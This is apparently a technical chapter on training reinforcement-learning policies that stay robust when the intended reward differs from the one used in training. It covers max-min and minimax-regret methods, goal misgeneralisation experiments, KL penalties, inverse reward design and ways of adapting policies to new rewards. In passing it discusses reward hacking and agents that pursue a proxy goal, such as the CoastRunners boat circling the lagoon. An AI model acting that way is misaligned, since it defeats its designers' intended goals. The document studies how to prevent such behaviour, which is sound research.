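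The average rule needs no new algorithm, because return is a weighted sum of rewards, so maximising the average return is the same as ordinary training on the average reward. The difficulty is choosing how much weight to give each candidate reward. Marklund and colleagues interpret these weights as the designer's uncertainty. A designer could write down the intended reward given enough time, but can't tell which specification is right before doing that work.

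Max-min depends on the overall level of each reward. Adding 0.50 to both actions under reward 2 leaves every regret unchanged, but the worst return of A rises to 0.70 while that of C rises only to 0.50, so max-min over single actions now selects A. Minimax regret is unaffected by such constants but depends on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the original example had a third action, D, which returns 0 under reward 1 and 0.70 under reward 2. The worst regret would then be 0.50 for A, 0.40 for C and 0.90 for D, so minimax regret over single actions would select C instead of A.

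If the deployment reward lies outside the set but differs from some member by at most φ, the linear bound implies that the return guaranteed by max-min falls by at most Hφ and the bound on regret from minimax regret rises by at most 2Hφ. These guarantees soon become too weak to be useful as φ grows.

### When training can't tell two rewards apart

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when training supports several rewards equally or almost equally well, and the policy acts in deployment as if it had learned the wrong one. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right end of the level during training, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the right end both fit the training data.

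*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports that Langosco and colleagues prevented the failure in CoinRun by moving the coin in 2% of training levels. They didn't test smaller percentages.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what happens when such levels are rarer. They call the reward used in training the true goal. A proxy goal is another reward that favours similar behaviour in most training levels but, unlike a proxy reward, is not used in training. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level is distinguishing, with margin m, if some policy optimal for the proxy goal loses more than m of the true return.

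Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that a share p of training levels and a share q of deployment levels are distinguishing. Real training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If p is at most ε, that policy may pursue the proxy goal everywhere. It would then lose nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average training regret would be at most p, but its deployment regret would exceed q · m. With p = 0.001, q = 1 and m = 0.8, a policy can be within 0.001 of the best training return and still lose more than 0.8 in deployment. The theorem proves that training could end this way, but doesn't establish how often it will.

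Minimax regret training replaces the fixed mix of levels with an adversary, a program that searches for the levels on which the current policy has the most regret. If the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy plays every level optimally, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy trained to within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels in deployment. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best on every possible mixture is within ε of the minimax-regret optimum. If the adversary only finds levels whose regret is within δ of the worst, the limit becomes ε + δ.

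A max-min adversary looks for levels with low return instead, and the lowest returns come from unsolvable levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in a maze task, unsolvable levels made up about 80% of the adversary's selection for most training mixes, compared with about 18% for ordinary levels. The resulting policies did badly even on ordinary levels. Regret is zero on an unsolvable level, so a regret-maximising adversary soon discards it.

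The guarantee requires the policy to observe all relevant information. In the example with actions A and C, the agent can't tell which reward applies, so its worst-case regret is at least 0.11. If deployment always uses reward 1, the minimax-regret policy loses 0.11 per decision, while always choosing A would lose nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to their bound to account for this difference, and suggest that a refinement by Beukman and colleagues (2024) could address it.

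A more basic limit on this method's use against reward shift is that the adversary varies the levels but never the reward. The proof assumes that the developer can train on distinguishing levels and that the reward function is correct on those levels. Minimax regret over levels can therefore make a policy learn the reward its developers wrote, but can't prepare it for one written later.

### How many distinguishing levels each method needs

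Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory on three grid worlds in which a mouse moves through a maze.

- In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. In ordinary levels the cheese is in the top left corner, and in distinguishing levels it can be anywhere.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish but lies elsewhere in distinguishing levels. The researchers gave the mouse six copies of the dish's position as input, which made it easier to learn to follow the dish.
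- In Keys and Chests, the mouse uses keys to open chests. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The experiments compared domain randomisation, which is ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, with two adversarial methods. Robust prioritised level replay (PLR⊥) stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits could copy and vary a distinguishing level but couldn't create one from an ordinary level.

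Estimating regret on a level requires a value for the best possible return. One method used the highest return the agent had achieved on that level. The other calculated the exact maximum with a graph algorithm, which is possible only because the mazes are simple. The share of distinguishing levels in the underlying mix ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% included for comparison.

| Training method | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
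| --- | --- |
| Domain randomisation | About 10% in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, 1% in Cheese on a Dish |
| PLR⊥ and ACCEL, with either regret estimate | 1% or less in Cheese in the Corner |
| ACCEL with exact regret | 0.001%, the smallest positive share tested, in all three |
| ACCEL with edits that can create distinguishing levels | Can succeed with none |

The failures were cases of misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal. When training included too few distinguishing levels, agents trained by domain randomisation still did well on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels they earned a high return under the proxy goal. Training for much longer on Cheese on a Dish made domain randomisation only slightly more robust.

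The results depended heavily on the quality of the regret estimate. In Keys and Chests, a distinguishing level has few chests, so an agent seldom earns a high return there by chance. The best return seen so far is then well below the best possible return, so a regret estimate based on it is too low, and the adversary passes over the levels that would be most useful for training the agent. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. In Cheese in the Corner, even agents trained with the stronger methods failed to fetch the cheese in some positions.

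These methods lose little return when deployment resembles training. In both cheese tasks, every method in the main comparison scored well on ordinary levels regardless of the training mix. The methods need extra computation, though, because the adversary has to run the agent on new levels to estimate its regret.

If the reward function is wrong on distinguishing levels, the method could make matters worse, because the adversary shows the agent rare levels more often and designers are least likely to have checked the reward on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such cases and leave the problem to future work.

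### Training against the worst reward that fits the proxy

In Liu and colleagues' method, the adversary chooses the reward itself. The designer supplies a proxy, a reference policy π₀ and a correlation ρ. The adversary can choose any reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy, and a given mean and standard deviation, over the states and actions that π₀ visits. Training then maximises the policy's return under the worst of these rewards.

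The set of rewards is infinite in most tasks, so testing each one is impossible. Liu and colleagues find the worst reward with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter argument gives the same answer.

1. Rescale the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under π₀, and call the result z. Let z̄ be its average under the new policy π, and let w be how many times as often π visits a state and action as π₀ does.
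2. Every reward in the set, rescaled in the same way, equals ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · u. Here u has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with z. The adversary chooses u.
3. The average of a reward under π is the average of w times that reward under π₀. The ρz part therefore contributes ρz̄.
4. Split w − 1 into z̄ · z and a remainder that is uncorrelated with z. The variance of w − 1 is the chi-squared divergence χ² between the two visitation distributions, so the remainder has variance χ² − z̄². Only the remainder interacts with u, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality u can lower the average by at most √(χ² − z̄²).

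The worst rescaled return is therefore

ρz̄ − √((1 − ρ²)(χ² − z̄²)).

The worst reward function gives a lower reward to whatever π does more often than π₀ when the proxy doesn't explain the increase. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty uses all of χ², so it also penalises changes that the proxy does explain.

The courier chooses among roads A, B and C, which have a proxy pay of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.30. The reference policy picks roads at random, and under this policy the correlation between the proxy and the intended pay is 0.76. If the designer also knows the intended pay's mean and standard deviation, only two pay scales fit: (0.45, 0.60, 0.30), which pays most on road B, and (0.62, 0.39, 0.34), which pays most on road A. The table gives returns over ten deliveries.

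| Policy | Proxy pay | Pay favouring B | Pay favouring A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random roads | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Always A | 5.50 | 4.50 | 6.21 |
| Always B | 5.00 | 6.00 | 3.86 |
| A on 5/9 of deliveries, B on 4/9 | 5.28 | 5.17 | 5.17 |

The last row is the max-min policy, which is also the policy at the corner of the training path, where the intended return peaked. If the proxy is exactly right, the max-min courier earns 0.22 less than one who always takes road A. Under minimax regret over the same two pay scales, the courier would take road A 61% of the time.

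In larger tasks, the algorithm has to estimate these quantities from samples.

1. Run the reference policy, and use its average proxy reward and standard deviation to rescale the proxy.
2. Run the current policy and calculate its average rescaled proxy reward.
3. Train a second neural network, the discriminator, to tell the current policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Its output gives an estimate of w, and hence of χ².
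4. Update the policy to raise the worst-case return, then repeat from step 2.

The discriminator needs much more training than Laidlaw and colleagues gave it. An undertrained discriminator misses the places that the reference policy rarely visits, where the proxy is least reliable.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on five tasks. The chatbot task again used a small reward model as the proxy for a larger one. The worst-case scores are on a scale where the reference policy scores 0, and they exclude behaviour that policy never showed.

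| Task | Intended return, reference | Intended return, χ² penalty | Intended return, max-min | Worst-case score, χ² penalty | Worst-case score, max-min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Diabetes (returns in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
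| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-min training beat the reference policy on intended return and the χ² penalty on worst-case score in all five tasks. The χ² penalty had a higher intended return than max-min in three tasks, though Liu and colleagues point out that it is usually tuned using the intended reward. Better training of the discriminator explains part of the difference in worst-case scores. With a fully trained discriminator, the χ² penalty's worst-case score improved to −13,500 in the traffic task and −1.09 in the tomato task, where it beat max-min.

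The worst-case scores also show that the optimisation didn't find the exact max-min policy. A policy that copies the reference policy scores 0, so the exact max-min policy can't score below 0. All five trained policies scored below 0, which makes them worse than the unchanged reference policy by the method's own objective.

A version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features came closer to its goal. The adversary can choose only the weights. Under the worst weights, this version scored 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task, both better than the reference. Liu and colleagues then let the adversary use features that matter to the intended reward but were missing from training, such as commute time in place of speed. The scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so a policy guaranteed to beat the reference within the assumed set of rewards can do worse than the reference outside it.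 Designers can still use the adversary's weights to identify the features the policy is most likely to exploit.

These experiments don't clearly show how much reward is lost by protecting against a shift that doesn't occur, because Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy on the proxy alone for comparison. Max-min scored slightly higher on the proxy than the χ² penalty in traffic (1,547 against 1,543) and lower with the tomatoes (8.24 against 9.10).

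With a badly chosen ρ, the max-min policy had a lower intended return than the reference policy. This happened in 23 of 36 combinations of task and ρ when Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 in every task except the chatbot. In the traffic task, only 0.3 and 0.4 gave an improvement. A low ρ should in theory be cautious because it keeps the policy close to the reference, so the poor results at 0.1 and 0.2 suggest that optimisation failed there too.

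Liu and colleagues say that they chose the ρ with the best worst-case score. But scores at different values of ρ aren't directly comparable, because a higher ρ allows fewer reward functions, which makes the worst one milder for any policy with a positive average proxy score. In the tomato task they chose 0.4, although 0.2 had the better score (−0.72 against −1.37). The policy at 0.4 did spend far less time in situations that the reference policy never reached.

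They suggest estimating ρ by scoring a sample of the reference policy's behaviour with the intended reward. If 100 independent samples gave a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.63, and a cautious designer would use the lower end. They also suggest, but haven't tested, minimising the worst regret over all values of ρ. Neither method helps where the reference policy never goes, because the correlation doesn't constrain rewards there.

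Disagreement between estimates can also show where a reward is doubtful. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives less weight to rewards where several value networks disagree or where annotators give different scores. The method assumes that the reward error is at most some increasing function of this disagreement. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, and competitive performance when the reward was right. However, the annotators were simulated. If real annotators all made the same mistake, they would agree, and the method would not discount the wrong reward.

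### What an entropy or KL penalty protects against

Developers already train with entropy bonuses, which give some protection against changes in the reward. Liu and colleagues credit Derman and colleagues (2021) with proving that training with an entropy bonus is equivalent to max-min training over a set of rewards. They also cite Eysenbach and Levine, who showed that policies trained this way are robust to some adversarial changes in the reward.

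Convex duality gives the exact set. Suppose training maximises the return under r minus α times the KL divergence from a reference policy π₀ in each state. The penalty protects against every reward r′ for which, in every state s,

average over a from π₀ of exp[(r(s, a) − r′(s, a))/α] ≤ 1.

To see why, call r − r′ the cut and consider one state.

1. Let q(a) = π₀(a) · exp(cut(a)/α). The condition requires these numbers to add up to at most 1.
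2. Rearranging, the cut for action a is α · log(q(a)/π₀(a)). Its average under the policy π is what the adversary takes from the return.
3. This average is largest when q equals π, and it is then exactly α times the KL divergence of π from π₀.

The return under the worst reward in the set therefore equals the penalised return, so maximising one maximises the other. An entropy bonus is equivalent, up to a constant, to a KL penalty with a uniform π₀.

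For the courier with two roads, let α = 0.05 and let π₀ be a coin toss. After training on pay of 0.55 for road A and 0.50 for road B, the courier takes road A 73% of the time. The worst reward in the set pays 0.531 on both roads, which is less than the training pay for A and more than that for B, so the courier's choice no longer matters. Under every reward in the set, this courier earns at least 0.531 per delivery.

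In this set, the reward for an action that π₀ chooses half the time can fall by at most α log 2, or 0.035, and the reward for one that π₀ chooses 1% of the time can fall by at most 0.23. The average reward under π₀ can't fall. The deployment reward (0.45, 0.60) keeps that average the same but is outside the set, because it lowers road A's reward by 0.10, and the limit is 0.035. The average in the condition is then 3.76, and no rise in road B's reward could make up for the fall in road A's.

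Raising the limit from 1 to 3.76 enlarges the set just enough to include this pay. The best policy stays the same, but its guaranteed return falls by α log 3.76, from 0.531 to 0.465 per delivery. Under the deployment pay, the courier earns 0.490. The penalty therefore gives some protection against the change of reward, since always taking road A would earn only 0.45, but it doesn't find the best policy for the new reward, which is to always take road B and earn 0.60.

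Because the condition applies to each state separately, the penalty gives little protection against a reward that is wrong about a whole state. If every action in some state is worth 0.5 less than r indicates, the average is exp(0.5/α), or about 22,000 at α = 0.05. Raising the limit that far would lower the guarantee by 0.5 per visit, the full size of the error. This helps explain why a KL penalty on actions did so little for the simulated diabetes patient, who drifted into states where the proxy reward was too high. Liu and colleagues' condition, by contrast, covers all states together.

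If the reward doesn't change, the penalty reduces the expected reward of a single decision by at most α · log(1/p), where p is the probability that the reference policy π₀ gives to the best action. For the courier, this limit is 0.035 per delivery, and the actual loss is 0.013. For a language model that initially gives its best answer a probability of one in a million, the limit is 0.69 at the same α. Protecting against a reward change therefore sacrifices little reward when π₀ already chooses the best action fairly often.

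### Treating the written reward as evidence

Max-min training needs someone to define the set of candidate rewards. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, infers the likely candidates from the reward the designer wrote and the environment they wrote it for. The designer probably tried out the reward in that environment, or at least imagined its effects there, so the written reward is good evidence only about situations that arose there.

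Bayes' rule makes this precise. The probability that r′ is the intended reward, given that the designer wrote r, is proportional to

P(r′) · P(designer writes r | r′).

A natural choice is to make the second factor grow exponentially with the return, measured by r′, that the policy produced by r earns in the training environment. This assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour there, but may still make mistakes.

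Suppose the designer could have written a reward that sends the courier down road A or one that sends the courier down road C, and wrote the one for A. Before this choice is observed, the intended pay on A and C is equally likely to be (0.55, 0.30) or (0.45, 0.50). Over ten deliveries, road A earns 2.5 more than road C under the first candidate and 0.5 less under the second. With a scale of 1 in the exponent, the designer would write the observed reward with probability 92% under the first candidate and 38% under the second. The first candidate's probability therefore rises to 0.92/(0.92 + 0.38), or 71%.

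Now suppose that road B was closed during training and the designer wrote 0.60 for it without much thought. That number had no effect on the courier's behaviour, so it is almost no evidence of what road B is worth. Before reading the reward function, the designer's colleagues thought B was equally likely to be worth 0.90 or 0.10, and they should still think so. When B opens, a courier trained on the written reward takes it. A courier who maximises the average return over the candidates stays on road A, because A averages 0.71 × 0.55 + 0.29 × 0.45 = 0.52 and B averages 0.50. Max-min also avoids B, because B might be worth only 0.10.

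If the written 0.60 was right and road A is worth 0.55, staying on road A loses 0.05 of reward per delivery. More generally, the method loses the most reward when the designer did think carefully about situations outside training, because it then discards sound information.

The inference goes wrong if the written reward already produced bad behaviour in training and the designer didn't anticipate it. Circling the lagoon was the optimal behaviour for the CoastRunners score on the training course, so the formula, taken literally, would count the designer's choice of that score as evidence that they wanted circling. The method also gives no weight to rewards outside the candidates. If no candidate includes the harm to residents along road B, more evidence about pay won't reveal it.

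Inverse reward design could in principle give minimax regret training a way to handle uncertainty about the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that future methods treat the goal as uncertain in the rare levels where candidate rewards disagree, and look for behaviour that is safe despite that uncertainty. An adversary would find these levels, and the policy would act cautiously in them instead of maximising the given reward.

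## Adapting a trained policy to a new reward

If developers learn the deployment reward r′ only after training, they could start again with r′, but much of what training produced doesn't depend on the reward. The dynamics and the visit counts of every policy trained so far stay the same. Depending on the method, developers can reuse the old policies' values, the data, a model of the environment or the policy itself.

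### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that are weighted sums of features. A feature vector f(s, a, s′) describes what happens in one step, such as how many parcels and letters the courier delivers. A weight vector w states what each feature is worth, so the reward is f · w. (The paper writes the features as φ, the symbol used here for shift size.)

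The successor features ψ(s, a) of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect after taking action a in state s. The weights are constants, so they come out of the sum:

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w.

Successor features obey a Bellman equation with features in place of rewards, so any algorithm that learns values can learn them. If each possible transition has its own feature, successor features are discounted visit counts, an idea Dayan proposed in 1993.

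If the weights change from w to w′, the old policy's values under the new reward are ψ · w′, so developers don't have to run the policy again. If w′ is unknown, they can estimate it by regression from a sample of transitions and their new rewards. This works only if the chosen features can express the new reward. For example, if the features count only parcels and letters, no weights can represent a reward for avoiding noise.

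### Combining old policies

These values also make it possible to combine several old policies. Generalised policy improvement takes, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of them:

π(s) = argmax over a of [max over i of Q^{π_i}(s, a)].

Suppose a dispatcher sends the courier north or south with equal probability. Four parcels and one letter are waiting in the north, and one parcel and four letters in the south. The courier loads the van with either parcels or letters, but not both, then delivers the load or goes home. One old policy was trained with a reward of 1 per parcel and nothing per letter, and another with the reverse. Each policy loads and delivers the kind of item it was rewarded for, and goes home if the van holds the other kind.

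The new reward is 1 per parcel and 0.8 per letter. The table gives the successor features as (parcels, letters), without discounting.

| District and first action | ψ, parcel policy | ψ, letter policy | Higher value under the new reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North, load parcels | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | 4.0 |
| North, load letters | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| South, load parcels | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1.0 |
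| South, load letters | (0, 0) | (0, 4) | 3.2 |

The combined policy loads parcels in the north and letters in the south, which gives the optimal average return of 3.6. The parcel policy averages 2.5 and the letter policy 2.0. The parcel policy's values alone would not have led to this plan, because that policy never delivers letters, so loading them has no value under it.

If the old policies' values are exact, the combined policy is never worse than any of them. In each state, the courier could take its chosen action, follow one of the old policies from then on, and do at least as well as under the best old policy. Applying the rule again at each later step can't lower that value. If the values are wrong by up to ε, Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) relative to the best old policy.

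However, the rule evaluates each action as if an old policy would choose every action after it, so it can miss a better plan that no old policy would complete.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The paper also compares the combined policy with the best policy for the new reward. If the old policies were optimal for weights w₁, …, w_n, the loss is at most

[2/(1 − γ)] · (f_max · min over j of ‖w′ − w_j‖ + ε),

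where f_max is the length of the longest feature vector. The guarantee therefore weakens with the distance from the new reward to the nearest one used in training.

The distance term follows from the single-shift bound. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shift size between the new reward and the nearest old one is at most f_max · ‖w′ − w_j‖. Substituting this for φ in 2φ/(1 − γ) gives an upper bound on the loss of the nearest old policy, and the combined policy does at least as well. With exact values, the nearest old policy alone has the same guarantee, so the bound doesn't reflect any benefit from combining policies.

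In the delivery example, the shift size from the parcel reward is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. The finite-horizon version of the bound allows a loss of 2 × 2 × 3.2 = 12.8, more than any policy can earn, but the actual loss is zero.

In principle, developers could train enough policies to have one near every reward they might need. With γ = 0.9 and f_max = 1, guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires an old weight vector within 0.05 of the new one. For three weights, each between −1 and 1, a regular grid that meets this requirement needs about 43,000 policies.

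### Results on new rewards

Barreto and colleagues needed far fewer policies. In their first experiment, an agent crossed four rooms to a goal, picking up or avoiding three classes of object on the way. The value of each class changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks in total. Their method's average return was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning. The results show faster adaptation rather than immediate success, because the agents kept learning during each task.

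Zero-shot transfer is a harder test, because the agent must perform under a new reward without any further training. In the paper's second experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on four of twelve target positions. Its performance on the other eight improved during this training. However, the features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the agent had learned to predict everything the new rewards depended on.

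Hossain and colleagues (2026) had less success when they applied successor features to their walking robots, with the same goals of speed, balance and efficiency. Across 12 combinations of environment and goal, the method beat the frozen controller in 2, tied in 4 and did worse in 6. Returns for the half-cheetah robot stayed within a few percent of the frozen controller's, but the hopper and the walker often fell early.

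This version had successor features for only one old policy, so it couldn't combine the strengths of several. It also scored 16 candidate actions per state, 8 of them random. The network was trained on a fixed dataset, so its predictions for random actions were probably unreliable, and choosing the action with the highest score favours overestimates.

### Collecting data before the reward exists

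Reward-free exploration keeps the data instead of the policies. Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, describe two phases:

1. The agent explores the environment and records states and actions, but no rewards.
2. Someone supplies a reward function, and the algorithm returns a policy whose return is within ε of the best.

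With high probability, the guarantee holds for every allowed reward function at once, including one chosen after seeing the data. It doesn't weaken as the new reward differs more from any earlier one.

Such a guarantee is possible because a return is a sum of visit counts times rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the data are sufficient to estimate every policy's visit counts with a total absolute error of at most ε/2, then every estimated return is within ε/2 of its true value under any reward function. The policy with the highest estimated return therefore has a true return within ε of the best. States that are rarely reached under any policy need little data, because they contribute little to any return.

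Qiao and Wang assume that transition probabilities and rewards are linear in d known features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to d²H⁵/ε², where H is the horizon and ε is the allowed loss. Halving the allowed loss therefore takes four times as many episodes, and doubling the horizon takes 32 times as many. The best known lower bound grows only as H², so a better algorithm may reduce the dependence on the horizon.

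Exploration also requires changing the policy that collects the data. The algorithm does this H times, exploring one step of the episode at each deployment. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, prove that any algorithm with a reasonable amount of data per deployment needs on the order of H deployments, up to logarithmic factors. If the agent can deploy only deterministic policies, it needs on the order of dH. The number of deployments grows with H because an agent can't explore the later steps until it has found out how to reach them. In medicine, for example, patients may leave a study if the first stage of treatment fails, so there is little data on the second stage.

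Old training data rarely meet this standard. If a courier trained on r and settled on road A, the log contains almost no data about road B, whatever the new reward is.

### A model that serves several rewards

Another way to reuse training data is to fit a model of the environment and replan with it under each new reward. If the model were exact, planning would give the optimal policy for any r′. A simple model can't be exact, and its errors may matter under one reward but not another.

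Sharma and colleagues compare three ways to fit a simple model:

- Maximum likelihood makes the model's predictions as accurate as possible, including predictions that no decision depends on.
- Decision-focused learning chooses the model whose plans earn the most in the true environment under the training reward.
- Robust decision-focused learning maximises the average return over a range of possible rewards, while keeping the return under the training reward above a set level. (The printed objective minimises the average, but the rest of the paper makes clear that this is a misprint.)

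The robust method works because many models can lead to equally good plans under the training reward. Ordinary decision-focused learning selects one of these models arbitrarily, while the robust method selects one that also leads to good plans under other rewards.

In one test, an agent moved 1.5 units per step in one direction and 5 in the other, but the model had to use a single step size for both. The training reward depended only on the first direction, so decision-focused learning learned a value near 1.5. This gave bad plans when the reward changed to depend on the second direction. Maximum likelihood learned the average, 3.25.

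Another experiment used a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours. The reward gave tumour reduction a weight of 0.75 in training and between 0.5 and 1 in deployment. For patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, the robust model's plans shrank tumours by about 35%, compared with 20% for the ordinary decision-focused model. When more doses were acceptable, both models achieved about 50%. With no limit on how far its training return could fall, the robust model's return under the training reward was still 95% of the decision-focused model's.

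The models that produced better plans made less accurate predictions. The typical error for drug concentration was 0.14 with maximum likelihood, 1.70 with the robust method and 3.94 with ordinary decision-focused learning. The robust model overestimated the concentration late in treatment, which made the planner withhold doses when side effects had more weight. The researchers chose simple models partly so that people could inspect them, but a clinician who read the robust model as a description of the drug would be misled.

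The theory provides less support than the experiments do. For a decision-focused model under a new reward, the paper bounds the gap between true and predicted optimal values by γr_max/(1 − γ)², where r_max is the largest reward. With γ = 0.9 and r_max = 1, the bound is 90, although no value can exceed 10. The robust model has a tighter bound only if training makes its errors small across the range of rewards.

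### Steering a policy that nobody may retrain

Sometimes the policy itself has to stay as it is, for example because the training data are no longer available. Hossain and colleagues leave the policy π frozen and combine it with a second policy ρ, trained separately for the new goal. Their product-of-experts rule is

π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s)^α · ρ(a|s)^(1 − α),

where α between 0 and 1 sets the influence of the frozen policy. Suppose the frozen courier takes road A 90% of the time and the new-goal policy takes it 20% of the time. At α = 0.5 the unscaled probabilities are √(0.9 × 0.2) = 0.42 for A and √(0.1 × 0.8) = 0.28 for B, so the combined courier takes road A 60% of the time. If the frozen policy never takes road B, neither does the combined one at any α above zero. This prevents untested actions, but it also means that the rule can't correct a courier who always takes road A.

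The rule is closely related to a KL-regularised update, which minimises

E[−log ρ(a|s)] + β · KL(π_new‖π).

The KL-regularised update gives a policy proportional to π · ρ^(1/β). If β = α/(1 − α), raising this to the power α gives the product-of-experts rule. A positive power doesn't change which action is most likely, so the most likely action is the same under both methods. The probabilities can still differ. In the courier example, road A has a probability of 69% under the KL-regularised update and 60% under the product-of-experts rule.

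The robots' policies are normal distributions, whose most likely action is the mean. Robots that always take the mean action therefore behave identically under the two methods. (The paper also relates the two variances by a factor of 1 + β, which doesn't follow from the objective as printed. The correct factor is 1/α, but the variance has no effect on robots that take the mean.)

The main experiment covered 12 combinations of environment and goal, with 25 episodes per combination and setting. The best combined policy beat the frozen controller in 4 combinations, by 55 to 144 points of return, made no clear difference in 5, and did worse in 3. All three where it did worse had the speed goal, and return fell by 291 and 878 points for two versions of the hopper and by 2,030 for the walker. Hossain and colleagues attribute these drops to controllers that were already close to their top speed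 and became unstable when steered.

That count uses the setting that turned out best for each combination, so a developer who had to choose in advance would do worse. The table gives average returns under the new goals, with α fixed at 0.5. It also includes two methods that shift the frozen controller's action in the direction that a learned value function (a critic) predicts will raise the return.

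| Method | Speed | Balance | Efficiency | All 12 | Better than frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen controller | 2,500.8 | 1,613.5 | 405.9 | 1,506.7 | – |
| Product of experts | 1,287.8 | 1,434.0 | 385.9 | 1,035.9 | 2 of 12 |
| New-goal policy alone | 598.2 | 1,164.5 | 283.2 | 682.0 | 2 of 12 |
| Critic trained with CQL | 2,056.9 | 1,601.8 | 410.1 | 1,356.3 | 4 of 12 |
| Critic trained with IQL | 2,482.5 | 1,427.6 | 405.1 | 1,438.4 | 5 of 12 |

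No method beat the frozen controller on average. On its own training goals, the new-goal policy earned less than half as much reward as the frozen controller, so it was a poor guide for steering.

Hossain and colleagues present the rule mainly as protection against a poor new-goal policy. With a random new-goal policy, the combined controller earned 1,499.8, against 1,410.5 for the frozen one. But when they added noise to a trained new-goal policy, the combined controller earned only 639.6. The rule weights each policy's mean action in inverse proportion to its variance, so a policy with lower variance has more influence. The random policy may have had high variance and therefore little influence, while the noisy one may have kept a low variance around bad actions.

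The same weighting means that the new-goal policy can determine most of the action even at α = 0.9, which nominally gives the frozen policy 90% of the weight. If the new-goal policy's standard deviation is a tenth of the frozen policy's, its precision is 100 times higher, and its share of the mean is (0.1 × 100)/(0.1 × 100 + 0.9), or 92%. This may help explain why a walker trained partly on expert data did so badly when it was steered towards speed at α = 0.9. Its return fell from 4,920 to 78 and its episodes ended early.

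That result comes from a further test on harder datasets, which scored the robots by the simulator's standard reward instead of the new goals. It therefore doesn't measure deployment regret, though a walker that falls at once is unlikely to do well on any of these goals. According to the paper's text, steering hurt performance at every α in all nine combinations with expert data. The detailed results include two exceptions, both for the hopper. In one of them, steering raised the return from 1,468.5 to 2,561.9.

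The paper also gives a lower bound on the improvement over the frozen policy:

[1/(1 − γ)] · (average advantage) − [2γ/(1 − γ)²] · ε_A · δ.

The advantage here is calculated for the new policy's actions, under the frozen policy and the new goal. Its largest absolute value in any state is ε_A, and δ is the largest total variation distance between the frozen and new policies in any state. At γ = 0.99 the second coefficient is 19,800. The first term can't exceed 100ε_A, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if δ is below 100/19,800, or about 0.005. The measured δ was close to 1. At that value the bound allows a very large loss whatever the policy does, and the researchers use it only to describe the trade-off.

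### Giving a language model a revised specification

Developers can also give a language model a revised specification as text, in the instructions before the user's message, without changing the model's parameters. Because the text so far is the state, the new instructions put the same policy in a different state, where it may act differently. Barreto and colleagues discuss a related design by Schaul and colleagues (2015), in which a value network takes a description of the goal as an input. How well this works depends on the range of rules covered in training. A model that has learned to follow many kinds of written rule may follow a new one, but it is less likely to follow a clause that conflicts with a strong habit from training.

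A second approach changes the probabilities of the old model's answers directly. If the old model is optimal for the old reward r with a KL penalty of weight β, multiplying its probabilities by exp((r′ − r)/β) and rescaling them gives the optimal policy for the new reward r′ with the same penalty. In practice, a developer could draw several answers from the old model and choose one with probability proportional to this factor. Similarly, *DExperts* (2021) combines a base language model with expert models during text generation.

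Sampling can only select answers that the old model produces. Suppose an old rule taught the model to refuse some type of question 999 times in 1,000, and the revised rule requires an answer. A hundred samples would include at least one answer only about 10% of the time. Retraining can make such answers common, whereas sampling requires a new search for every question. But retraining on a slightly different reward can change a model's behaviour a great deal, as in Xu's experiments. A change to the prompt is easy to reverse.

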